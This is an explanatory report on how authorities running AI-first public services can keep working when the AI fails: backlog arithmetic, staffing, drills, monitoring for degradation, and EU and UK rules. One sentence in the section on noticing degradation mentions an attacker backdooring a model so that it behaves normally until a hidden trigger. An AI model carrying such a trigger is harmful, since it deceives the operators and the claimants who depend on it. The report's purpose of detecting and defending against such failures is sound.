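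The reviewers also found that the HSE had no senior person in sole charge of cybersecurity and almost no written plans for restoring its systems after an attack that wide. Without a plan, technicians have to decide what to repair first while hospitals wait, so staff have to work by hand for longer.

The finding about records matters most for an AI-first service, which inherits no paper files. According to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*, the parts of the health service that coped best relied on paper patient records. These places may also have offered simpler care, so paper may not fully explain the difference. But staff who had a patient's history in a folder could continue treatment, while equally skilled colleagues elsewhere had lost that history. Korean officials had the same problem after the Daejeon fire.

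Ireland was also lucky, because on 20 May the criminals posted a link to a key that unlocked the files. The reviewers thought recovery would otherwise have taken considerably longer. An authority that sets its tolerance by the length of the Irish outage would be assuming that its own attackers will also release a key.

### How a backlog grows and shrinks

An invented national benefits scheme shows how a short outage can cause a long delay. Its AI decides 10,000 claims each working day. The authority has kept 60 people who can each decide 25 claims a day by hand, compared with ten for a caseworker in the smaller housing office, where claims are more complex. Together they can decide 1,500 a day, or 15% of the normal number.

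Two formulas give the size of the backlog and the time needed to clear it:

backlog = days of outage × (new claims per day − claims decided by hand per day)

days to clear = backlog ÷ (claims the restored system can decide per day − new claims per day)

In a ten-day outage, the backlog grows to 10 × (10,000 − 1,500) = 85,000 claims. If the restored system can decide 12,000 claims a day but receives 10,000 new ones, it can clear only 2,000 a day from the backlog. Clearing the whole backlog then takes 85,000 ÷ 2,000 = 42.5 working days, so each day of outage adds more than four days of recovery.

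The table compares several ways to improve this result, changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Backlog after the outage | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85,000 | 43 |
| Twice as many staff (120) | 70,000 | 35 |
| Staff keep deciding claims by hand after the restart | 85,000 | 24 |
| Restored system can decide 14,000 claims a day | 85,000 | 21 |
| Outage lasts five days | 42,500 | 21 |

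Doubling the staff helps least with the backlog. Extra computing capacity after the restart may be a much cheaper way to clear it, especially if the authority can rent that capacity for a month. But this doesn't help people who need money during the outage, and helping them is the main reason to keep staff.

If the office always takes the oldest claim first, nobody waits more than 8.5 working days, even though the backlog takes 43 days to clear. The longest wait is the length of the outage multiplied by the share of claims that staff can't decide by hand, or 10 × 0.85. An authority that can tolerate waits of five working days could therefore cope with an outage of just under six. This assumes that every claim can wait equally long, which is rarely true.

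### When triage stops working

Triage means sorting cases so that the most urgent come first. If 1,000 of the 10,000 daily claims are urgent, the 60 staff can decide all of them on the day they arrive and have time for 500 others. If 2,000 are urgent, 500 urgent claims a day go undecided, and 5,000 are waiting after ten days. Staff can decide every urgent claim on the day it arrives only if there are no more than 1,500 a day. Above that, they have to choose which urgent claims to delay, however well they sort them.

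The limit is lower if people have to sort the claims. Reading each of 10,000 claims for one minute would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 22 people. The remaining 38 could decide only about 950 claims, fewer than the 1,000 urgent ones. The application form should therefore ask for something a simple program can sort by, such as the date the claimant's money will run out. Some applicants would exaggerate, so staff would have to check a sample.

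Claims also become urgent while they wait. Suppose another 1,000 claims a day can safely wait up to five working days. In the first week the staff can make 500 extra decisions a day, and using these on the waiting claims lets them just keep up for ten days. By then 15,000 claims will have needed a decision, which is as many as 60 people can decide in that time. On the eleventh day they start to fall behind. A fallback that passes a two-day exercise could therefore fail in the third week, even if staff keep working at the same speed.

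The figure of 1,500 is also correct only if nobody is ill or on holiday. If one person in ten is away, it falls to 1,350. Managers can cancel leave for a few days, but not for months.

### Three months without outside networks

*CI Fortify*, 2025 guidance from Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends that operators of power, water and other critical services be able to cut off their vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering those services. The guidance mainly concerns operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as pumps, switches and signals, but it also covers the "enabling systems" this equipment needs. It also recommends that operators be able to rebuild all of these systems quickly, in case an attacker is already inside.

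Cutting the connections is meant to keep attackers out, or contain them, during a crisis or war. The directorate warns that any automated process that crosses the boundary will probably have to be done by hand, and it lists staffing levels among the things that may make isolation difficult.

Heidi Hutchison, an official at the directorate, explained the choice of three months in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. An operator might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but losing it for three months would hurt the business, so the longer period forces it to plan properly. A three-month plan would also give it time to prepare if the crisis lasted longer. More than two months after the 2015 attack, Ukraine's electricity companies still could not operate their breakers remotely, so three months is not an extreme assumption.

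In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published more detailed advice on isolating vital systems. The agencies ask operators to plan for an "extended period" of isolation and to set a service delivery target, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day, based on what their most important customers need. This target resembles an impact tolerance, but it specifies the output to maintain rather than the disruption to accept.

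The advice includes a plan in five steps for an imaginary electricity company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop staff on site from reaching them through other networks.
3. Cut all links between the control systems and the company's other systems.
4. Cut less important links to the control systems of other utilities.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

Neither guide explains what to do about an AI service. If the AI runs in a remote data centre, the operator loses access to it by cutting the link, even though the AI still works. This would probably happen at the third step, so an operator might lose its AI because of a threat that never becomes an attack. But the operator chooses when to cut the link, so it can call in staff first.

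A private or government-owned cloud would not solve the problem, because the advice is to treat private clouds as outside connections too. A data diode would not solve it either, because the device lets data travel in only one direction. It could send pump readings to the AI but could not carry the AI's instructions back.

An operator could instead run a smaller AI model on its own computers inside the boundary. The operator would need spare parts, staff who understand the model, and a separate power supply and login system. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems miss security updates, and the model would also miss corrections from its supplier. The model's decisions could slowly get worse over three months, so the operator would still need people who could check them and take over.

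Under the guidance, complete isolation may not be feasible for services whose core work depends on the internet or on widely scattered sites. It recommends that these operators strengthen the connections they have to keep and prepare to rebuild quickly. It also recommends removing dependencies that prevent isolation, so a new AI-first service would do better to avoid depending on a remote model than to claim this exception because it can't work without one.

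### Staffing a long outage

A control room never closes, so each desk must be staffed for 168 hours a week, more than four people can cover at 38 hours each. Allowing for holidays and illness, each desk needs at least five people. If the AI normally does the work of three desks, the operator needs 15 more trained people for the three months, and it can't ask them all to postpone their holidays.

The guidance is a useful test for the invented scheme, although it does not apply to benefits offices. Over three months, or about 65 working days, the backlog would reach 552,500 claims. The restored system would take 276 working days, more than a year, to clear it. To avoid any backlog, the authority would need 400 people instead of 60.

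The authority could achieve nearly as much by simplifying the work. Someone who decides 25 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day spends 18 minutes on each. If staff only confirmed a claimant's identity and approved a standard provisional payment, they might need three minutes, and sixty people could then handle 9,000 claims a day. The Korean disease agency similarly replaced full reports with a short form. The authority would still have to decide every claim properly later and recover some overpayments, but most claimants would have money in the meantime. The law would have to allow such payments, and the authority would need to set the standard amounts before the failure.

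### Paying for people who are rarely needed

Suppose each member of staff costs £40,000 a year. Sixty would cost £2.4 million, or about £1 for each of the 2.5 million claims the scheme decides annually. Four hundred would cost £16 million, or £6.40 a claim. About £1 a claim is a modest price for a fallback, and the real cost is lower because the 60 can handle appeals and difficult cases while the AI is working. Finding useful daily work for 400 would be much harder.

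The authority could enlarge its staff cheaply with reservists, either former caseworkers or people with other jobs, whom it trains and pays for a few days each year. Paying 340 of them for ten days of practice annually would cost roughly £620,000, the equivalent of about 15 full-time posts. Employing them permanently would cost £13.6 million.

But not all reservists will come, and those who do will be slower. If half of them arrived on the first day and worked at half speed, they would decide 2,125 claims a day. This would reduce the backlog after a ten-day outage from 85,000 claims to 63,750. It would also raise the limit for triage from 1,500 urgent claims a day to 3,625, which is probably the greater benefit. The reservists would need desks, working logins and access to the records, just as extra staff in Swanwick would have needed more than seven terminals.

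A government can also use people it already employs for emergencies. Ireland's Defence Forces were among the organisations that helped after the attack on the HSE, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Report on the Accounts of the Public Services 2021* (2022). They helped restore access to the systems, which is different from treating patients. Soldiers could carry files or answer telephones for a benefits office, but they couldn't decide claims without training.

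Under mutual aid, neighbouring authorities agree to lend each other staff. This costs little and works well when a failure affects only one of them. It fails when they all use the same AI supplier, because an outage there leaves each authority needing its own staff. A shared reserve can therefore look large enough on ordinary days and still be too small when everyone needs it at once, as can the remote teams that help driverless taxis. The 2026 isolation advice warns of a similar problem with outside help, since operators in a crisis will compete for the same suppliers, fuel and repair specialists. An authority should prefer partners that use a different model, or none, and agree in advance who gets help first.

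An organisation can cross-train its other employees to do the work in an emergency. Prestwick's staff already had terminals and knew air traffic control, so teaching some of them to enter full flight plans might have added capacity without hiring anyone. It would have helped only slightly with 800 plans an hour, though, and those staff had their own work that day. A benefits authority should choose people whose usual tasks can wait for as long as the outage it is planning for. Fraud investigators and policy staff might be suitable for ten days, but after three months their own backlog would be a problem too.

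## How can an authority tell whether its fallback works?

An authority can tell whether its fallback works by having the people named in the plan try to handle claims without the AI. The fallback is usable only if they can find the records, make correct decisions and pay claimants. Even an authority with sixty caseworkers, 340 reservists and an agreement with its neighbours may not know whether they can do this until they try.

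Hospitals that rehearse computer outages often find a gap between the plan and what staff can do. Two hospital groups found problems this way that a review of the written plan would have missed. Aspirus Health, an American group, talked through an outage with its staff in five regional exercises. Many staff had never practised keeping records on paper, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *When systems go dark*. They also found that one copy of each form was not enough, because the paper had to pass through several departments. Yale New Haven Health's *Epic downtime drills ensure units are ready* describes backup computers that someone had unplugged from the generator sockets or moved without telling the IT department.

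Staff may also ignore the official procedure. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, studied an English hospital that lost its pathology system for three weeks. Staff relied mostly on informal workarounds despite having formal guidance. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, but staff disagreed strongly about whether a major incident could have happened. Observers at a drill should therefore record what staff do, since a workaround may be safer than the official procedure or may hide a new risk.

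### Shelby's framework

In July 2026 Shelby proposed the AI Resilience Framework, which helps financial firms look for such gaps before they test anything. It has five steps:

1. List every AI component that each important service depends on, including AI inside products bought from vendors.
2. Rank each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it or work without it.
3. Decide how inaccurate the AI may become before the firm treats it as failed.
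4. Provide a fallback, staff it and exercise it.
5. Add up the firm's dependence on each AI supplier, because several minor uses of one model can amount to a major one.

The second step produces four tiers:

| Tier | AI component | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no replacement or fallback | Inform the board, plan for losing the supplier and try to create an alternative |
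| 2 | Critical, but the firm could replace it or work without it | Set a limit for working without it and rehearse regularly |
| 3 | Less critical, with no replacement or fallback | Contain it, and watch for critical services starting to use it |
| 4 | Less critical and replaceable | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

The imagined benefits office should keep its AI in Tier 1 until its twelve staff have shown that they can decide the urgent claims by hand. Shelby calls an unusable fallback "fictional", however well documented it is, and a critical component with a fictional fallback belongs in Tier 1. A retrofit's fallback was real at some point, but this office has never shown that its fallback works. Its managers would probably still choose Tier 2 because they assume the staff can do the work.

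Shelby illustrates the framework with three invented examples and reports no results from firms that have used it. The ranking also depends on judgement, so two managers could put the same AI in different tiers. He suggests a numerical score for the time and effort a replacement would take, and a drill could help to produce that score.

### Noticing that the AI is getting worse

Even a good fallback is useless if nobody knows when to start it. Staff notice quickly when an AI stops answering, but no outage alarm goes off if its answers get worse while still arriving on time.

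Shelby explains that a model can become unreliable while it keeps running, commonly because the cases change or the supplier changes the model. In one of his examples, a lender starts to serve a new group of customers. Its model still scores every application promptly, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new customers. The lender would still be within an impact tolerance that only limits the length of an outage. Sharma and Pursiainen add a third cause. An attacker can corrupt a model so that it behaves normally until a hidden trigger activates the fault, so a clean record doesn't prove the model is sound.

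Staff can't be relied on to notice faults either. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 20 German intensive care nurses looked after actors while researchers manipulated the patient monitors. Only about 60% of the nurses noticed. They could at least look at the patient, whereas a caseworker may see only the AI's letter.

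*From compute to care* describes CHARTwatch, an early warning system for hospital patients, which emails its project team if a script fails. If new data don't arrive, it can use older data for up to three hours. These are sensible precautions against interruptions, but a model can get worse even when every script runs and all the data are fresh.

The benefits office would need to check the answers themselves, and it could do this in three ways:

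- Each morning it could run old claims with known answers through the AI, to detect changes in the model.
- It could track the mix of new claims, such as the share from self-employed people, to detect changes in the claimants.
- Staff could decide a random sample of new claims without seeing the AI's answers, to detect wrong decisions whatever the cause.

If one working day in ten is a practice day, staff would decide 120 ordinary claims every ten working days. These claims could provide the random sample at little extra cost. Suppose the AI normally gets 2% of claims wrong, and managers treat it as failed if they find at least seven AI errors among the 120. The table shows how often this rule would raise an alarm, assuming staff correctly identify every AI error in the sample.

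| AI's error rate | Expected errors in the sample | Chance of an alarm | Wrong decisions issued in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 2.4 | 1% | 200 |
| 5% | 6 | 39% | 500 |
| 10% | 12 | 96% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 24 | Almost 100% | 2,000 |

The rule would nearly always detect an error rate of 10%, but the office might have sent out 1,000 wrong decisions by then. It would miss an error rate of 5% more than half the time. A larger sample would be more sensitive, but checking 50 claims a day would take five of the twelve staff. The old claims give a faster warning because the AI can process hundreds of them in a morning. But they can't reveal a problem that affects only new kinds of claim, so the office needs the sample too.

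### Who may switch the AI off

Each trigger needs a person who may act on it without asking for permission. The benefits office might adopt these rules:

| Trigger | Who acts | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The AI hasn't answered for 15 minutes | Any caseworker | Start the manual fallback |
| The AI gets too many old claims wrong | Duty supervisor | Let the AI propose decisions but not issue them |
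| The sample contains seven or more AI errors | Duty supervisor | Do the same, and review recent decisions |
| Security staff suspect tampering | Duty supervisor | Switch the AI off and check its records |
| Several awards look odd | Any caseworker | Pause awards of that type and tell the supervisor |

The last rule matters because the others detect only what somebody thought to measure. Technical staff should investigate the fault, but they shouldn't be able to block the switch to manual work while they do so. The supervisor also needs to know when to take the next step, such as turning away new claims that aren't urgent.

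Triggers that are easily set off will sometimes interrupt an AI that is working properly. If managers apply the sampling rule once every ten working days, it should raise a false alarm about once every four or five years, which seems acceptable. Staff would learn to ignore a trigger that went off every week.

### A drill from start to finish

The benefits office could aim to run for 72 hours without AI. Three days is far less than the three months that Australia's CI Fortify guidance recommends for isolating vital systems, but it is long enough for a queue to build up and staff to get tired.

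Before the drill, managers write down what counts as a pass. They tell a few organisers and observers the date but don't warn the other staff. The AI keeps deciding real claims, so no claimant has to wait. Staff receive copies of the same claims and work on them without the AI or anything that depends on it.

The organisers start timing when they cut off access. A caseworker has to notice, declare a failure and start the fallback. Staff then find the open cases, pick out the urgent ones and contact the officers who can sign awards. The organisers stop timing when staff reach safe manual control, because stopping at the first decision would make the office look much faster than it is. Staff have reached safe manual control when they are deciding claims at the required rate and with an acceptable number of errors.

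Over the next three days, observers count decisions and check a sample for errors. The organisers might add a complication on the second day, such as the absence of an officer who signs awards. Afterwards, staff enter their decisions in a test copy of the computer system, because recovery is part of the work, as it was for London's ambulance service in 2017.

The AI should return in advisory mode, in which it proposes decisions while people still make them. After a real failure, managers would also need to know the cause and have tested the repair. They could restore the AI's authority once its proposals had matched staff decisions often enough over a set period and people had looked into the disagreements. Staff should decide before they see its proposals, as on practice days.

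The office might get results like these:

| Measure | Required | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to safe manual control | 1 working day | 1 working day |
| Urgent claims decided each day after that | 100 | 84 |
| Errors in a checked sample | At most 5% | 4% |
| Staff who have done a drill in the past year | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Time to enter the manual decisions | 1 working day | 2 working days |

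The office failed the drill, but it now knows roughly how long its fallback would last. In a real outage, 100 urgent claims would arrive on the first day, before staff were ready. The queue would then grow by 16 a day and pass the office's limit of 240 on the tenth working day. Managers need to know both the speed and the error rate, because staff can go faster by checking less. The share of staff who have done a drill also matters, since a good result may depend on who was working that week.

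Operators can easily underestimate how long it takes to establish safe manual control. In a hypothetical chemical plant, they might expect to steady a distillation column by hand within half an hour. But if an AI had chosen the settings for three years, newer operators might never have run the column without it. The team would have to work out the normal settings again and coordinate with the units on either side. A plant could test this scenario, which is not based on results from a real plant.

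Passing one drill is weak evidence that a fallback is reliable. If a fallback fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A fallback that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single drill. To be 95% confident that it fails less than one time in ten, an office would need 29 passes in a row, which would take 29 years at one drill a year. Annual drills are more useful for finding faults to fix than for measuring reliability.

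### What grid operators and hospitals test

Organisations that run North America's high-voltage grid must test what happens if they lose a control centre. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* is a mandatory standard from the continent's grid reliability body. FERC, the US energy regulator, has approved the current version, EOP-008-2. It requires each operator to:

- put its backup fully into use within two hours
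- specify who has the authority to decide on the switch
- ensure that the main and backup systems don't depend on each other
- keep a copy of the plan at both sites
- update the plan within 60 days of any change that affects it
- test the plan every year, timing the switch and running the backup for at least two hours without a break.

NERC also grades violations by severity. It grades a test of less than half an hour as severely as no test, and failing to measure how long the switch takes is only one grade lower.

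An authority could copy most of this for an AI-first service. However, certified operators at the backup site still use computers to monitor and control the grid, so passing the test doesn't show that they could manage without computers. Two centres with separate equipment could also run copies of the same AI model and share its defects. Two hours is long enough to test the switch to the backup, but too short to show much about fatigue or a growing backlog.

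Hospital drills come closer to testing manual work. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the US health department, recommends at least one unannounced drill a year and a log of every test. It also recommends that each care area have enough paper forms for eight hours, and that the plan name who is in charge on the clinical and technical sides.

Eight hours would cover many ordinary faults. Bae and colleagues cite a study of 39 computer failures that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals over 20 years; 92% ended within hours. But eight hours would have been far too short for Ireland's health service in 2021. Longer exercises also raise different problems. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes a drill in which managers had to consider whether it was still safe to see patients on the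 third day, with test results piling up that doctors couldn't read.

*Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most detailed published accounts of a fallback exercise. It describes an exercise at a university hospital in Ulm, Germany, that compressed a 72-hour outage into three hours. The organisers couldn't switch off the hospital's network without endangering patients, so a second shift in the pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and computer centre worked with paper and disconnected equipment while the normal shift carried on.

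The hospital spent eight months preparing, which probably did more good than the three-hour drill. The share of units with a plan for a computer outage rose from 1.7% to 86.7%. Pfenninger and colleagues also consider the preparation more important than the drill. But the drill exposed faults that the preparation had missed. Mobile phones had poor reception in parts of the buildings, and a planned video conference failed because too many of the emergency phones couldn't connect to the internet.

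The Ulm team expected departments to manage between a quarter and a third of their normal work in a real outage. They based this estimate on the preparation, a survey and the departments' own reports, not on a direct measurement of three days' work. Participants rated the hospital's preparedness at 34%, a score the researchers converted from German school grades, where 1 is the best and 6 the worst. It corresponds to a grade of about 4.3.

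Some hospitals have measured how well staff did the work itself, though usually under easy conditions. Bae and colleagues ran a virtual outage at a South Korean hospital, in which 60 staff took all seven simulated patients from registration to payment. The hospital normally has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day. The network and a backup prescription program stayed on throughout, and all 60 staff had taken part in the previous year's drill.

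*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports on a real shutdown for an upgrade at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. For 90 minutes from 2 a.m., staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency system, taking an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds for each one. This is good evidence that the emergency system worked, but so few prescriptions, issued at night, can't show how well it would work on a busy morning.

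An unplanned switch to paper can lead to errors that a count of completed tasks would miss. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) compared paper drug charts with the electronic prescriptions after an intensive care system failed at a London hospital. It found 26 medication errors among 47 patients, even though pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts. A drill therefore needs somebody to check whether the work was right.

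There is some evidence that exercises help. Bae and colleagues cite a Swiss study of hospital pharmacies in which staff completed 69% of their tasks before disaster training and 84% afterwards.

### The 737 MAX trim wheel

A procedure can work in a quiet test and fail under real conditions, as the crew of a Boeing 737 MAX found. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal part of the tail. If the stabiliser moved when it shouldn't, the pilots' procedure was to cut off its electric motor and move the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel beside their seats.

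On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 activated MCAS, an automated system that pushes the aircraft's nose down. The crew cut power to the trim motor. The first officer tried to trim the aircraft by hand and told the captain that it wasn't working. The motor's power later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

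The crew had a manual procedure, but in flight it could require more force than they could apply. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the force of the air on the tail increases with speed. The pilots were also pulling back hard to keep the nose up, which put more load on the wheel they were trying to turn. Some simulators had not reproduced these forces properly, and Boeing corrected the simulator software after the accident. According to the revised checklist, slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn, and both pilots can turn it together.

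MCAS was conventional software on an aircraft with a long manual tradition, so applying its lesson to AI-first services is an inference. For the benefits office, the load is the number of claims, their difficulty and whatever else fails at the same time. A drill with twenty simple claims on a quiet morning tests the fallback without its load, as turning the trim wheel on a parked aircraft does. A realistic drill would give staff all 1,000 daily claims and make them find the 100 urgent ones. It would also block the telephones and logins that depend on the AI supplier, and include callers asking where their money was.

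### What to settle before launch

An authority has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. During its preparations, the Ulm hospital decided that one intensive care unit should print its prescription plan every day. Two other units were about to get similar software, so the hospital changed the specifications for those orders before the systems arrived. An authority buying an AI-first service could ask for:

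- a nightly copy of all open cases that staff can read without the supplier's software
- advance notice of every change to the model, with time to test it
- the right to switch the AI off for drills without a penalty
- a telephone number for urgent technical help, and a maximum response time
- a way to connect a different model if this one becomes unavailable.

Notice of changes is especially important when the model runs on the supplier's computers because, as Shelby acknowledges, its version may change without warning.

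The authority also needs a baseline record of how well people do the work by hand under normal conditions. A service that added AI later can take the baseline from its old records, but an AI-first service has to create one. Before opening, the benefits office could have its staff decide several hundred claims without AI and record their speed and errors. If staff later decided 84 urgent claims a day in a drill, managers could tell whether staff had lost skill or had never been able to decide 120. The office should repeat the measurement when the rules change, because the work may have become harder.

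Managers should write a rule for what happens if the pre-launch drill fails before they see the result, when they have less reason to argue that a near miss is good enough. The rule should name the person who can delay the launch, and that person's bonus or appraisal shouldn't depend on the opening date. Otherwise, a ministry with 90 days to launch an AI agent, as in the United Arab Emirates, would be under pressure to open first and fix the fallback later.

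An office that fails a drill may still be able to open in part of its area while the rest waits. If staff can handle only 84 of the 100 urgent claims a day, the office could start with an area that has about four-fifths of the expected claimants and expand after it passes another drill. This wouldn't be safe if the office failed because staff couldn't open the records, since a smaller office would have the same problem.

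### Are live drills worth the risk?

Drills take staff away from other work. The exercise in South Korea used about 80 hours of staff time, compared with about 150 for the previous year's conventional drill. A three-day drill for all twelve people in the benefits office would take 36 working days, or about £6,500 in pay at £40,000 a year each. The appeals and difficult cases they handle would have to wait. Pfenninger and colleagues point out that neither the German federal government nor the states fund such exercises, so hospitals have to pay for them.

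A full live drill, in which the office switched the AI off for three days, would be much harder on claimants, because 2,640 households would be waiting at the end. That is hard to justify as a routine test. A drill with copied claims avoids the delay, but it can't prove that a payment would reach a bank account, and staff may take less care when they know no one depends on the answer.

The office could instead have its staff decide 120 real claims a day without the AI. Nobody would wait longer than usual, and staff would have to use the real records, signatures and payment system. They might make more mistakes than the AI. If 4% of their decisions were wrong instead of 2%, three days of 120 claims would produce about seven extra errors. The AI could check each decision before the letter went out, and a second person could review any disagreement.

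This partial drill doesn't put staff under the pressure of 1,000 claims arriving at once, but the copied claims can. It also leaves the AI supplier's other systems running. To find hidden dependencies on that supplier, the office could disconnect everything the supplier provides for half an hour on a quiet evening and check whether staff can still log in, open a file and make a telephone call. The office would first need a tested way to reconnect, and it shouldn't run this test the night before rent is due.

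## What do laws and official guidance require?

An authority could open an AI-first service without a manual fallback, or never test the one it has, and break few laws. The rules that do exist create three duties that people often confuse:

- Supervision means that somebody watches the AI and can overrule it or switch it off.
- Continuity means that the service carries on when the AI isn't available.
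- A human alternative means that a citizen can deal with a person instead of the AI.

A benefits office may have human oversight and a way to correct errors but still lack a manual fallback. A supervisor with a stop button can prevent bad decisions but can't decide 1,000 claims a day. A help desk can correct one family's wrongful refusal but would be overwhelmed if every claimant came on the same morning.

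### Supervision under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include AI that judges whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, even if it only advises a caseworker, and AI that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The imagined benefits office would therefore have a high-risk system.

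The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. They must be able to understand its limits, spot unexpected behaviour, reject or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers may organise their own resources, and the article sets no minimum number of overseers. Article 14 does set a minimum when AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts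 on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires overseers to be competent to oversee the AI, but it doesn't require them to practise the work themselves. All twelve staff in the benefits office could complete a good course on the AI's weaknesses without ever deciding an ordinary claim. A court might still conclude that nobody can properly reverse a decision they couldn't have made themselves. Margondai and colleagues argue that laws of this kind call for human control without any theory of what people need to retake it. They add that researchers on "meaningful human control" assume people can always take over, which the evidence on fading skills contradicts.

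Article 26 can itself cause an outage, because a deployer that has reason to think its system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. If the benefits office suspended its system, its twelve staff would leave 880 claims undecided each day, and the article doesn't require the office to have a plan for them. Managers without a fallback would also have a strong motive to decide that the risk wasn't serious enough to report.

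Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a backup. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so both the redundancy and the plans are optional. A provider could instead choose a second server, which would not help caseworkers take over. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal problems and shortcomings in the article and noted that earlier research had paid it little attention.

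The high-risk category also doesn't depend on how much a service relies on its AI. *Essential Services* excludes systems that only indicate which office or official should assess a benefit application. ERREKA does similar work, routing documents for the provincial council of Gipuzkoa. It is probably outside the category too, even though the council would need four or five trained people to replace it.

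### When the AI Act's duties begin

These duties were due to apply to the benefits office from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as deciding benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

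The transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the official text, exempt high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that opened on 1 December 2027 could operate for two years and eight months before it had to comply, while one that opened a day later would have to comply from the start. A private water company has no final deadline, so its system could remain exempt until its design changed significantly.

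Guidance on how to comply is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) explain how to decide whether a system is high-risk, but leave explanation of the duties to later guidelines.

### Continuity under two EU directives

Two EU directives from 2022 deal more directly with keeping services running. One, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, aims to improve cybersecurity. Its Article 21, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires organisations to take measures for crisis management and business continuity, "such as backup management and disaster recovery". They must prepare for all hazards, including accidental fires as well as attacks.

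These measures are meant to protect computer systems and the places that house them. An AI-first office could keep excellent backups and restore its model within a day, yet have nobody who could decide a claim in the meantime. In January 2026 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out amendments to simplify NIS2.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, is about the service itself. It replaced a 2008 directive that covered only energy and transport. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to designate their critical operators, according to DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026). An operator's duties start ten months after its government notifies it, so many operators' duties will begin in 2027. Within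 public administration, the directive covers only central government, which would exclude a city's benefits office.

Article 13 requires these operators to take appropriate and proportionate measures to resist incidents and recover from them. When they plan for recovery, they must consider business continuity and alternative supply chains "to resume the provision of the essential service" (European Union, 2022). They must also consider training and exercises for their staff. A water company could meet these duties with a manual fallback, but it could also argue that a second automated system was enough.

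The Commission published more specific advice just before the deadline. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 13(5) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2026) recommend that operators:

- provide manual overrides for operational technology and define when people should use them
- consider keeping the ability to run hardware by hand if AI fails or somebody tampers with it
- test their continuity plans at planned intervals and update them after any serious incident
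- keep a roster of extra staff, with training and mutual aid agreements
- define the skills that critical roles need and plan who will succeed the people in them.

This is the fullest official description of a manual fallback in these instruments, but it isn't binding. It recommends running hardware by hand but doesn't mention making decisions by hand, so it suits a pumping station better than a benefits office. The guidelines recommend enough generator fuel for at least 72 hours but give no comparable figure for staff. They also suggest automating error-prone tasks to prevent human error, the same approach that, in Bainbridge's account, left operators with too little practice.

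The AI Act may not fill this gap for physical services. In water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure, it treats AI as high-risk only if the AI is a "safety component". The Commission's guidelines describe such components as directly protecting people or infrastructure but "not necessary for the system to function". Read literally, this definition would exclude an AI that a water network couldn't run without, even though that kind of AI most needs a fallback.

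An operator can't tell from its dependence on an AI whether the Act's duties apply. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* counts AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, and a city designed around it might be unable to manage its junctions without it. It leaves out AI that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid because the link to harm is indirect, even though a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability.

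### A stricter model from British finance

British financial regulators assume that systems will fail. As Shelby explains, a firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. It must map the resources each service depends on and show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The transitional period ended in 2025, so firms must now be able to do this, whether a service runs on AI or older software. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties on financial firms since January 2025.

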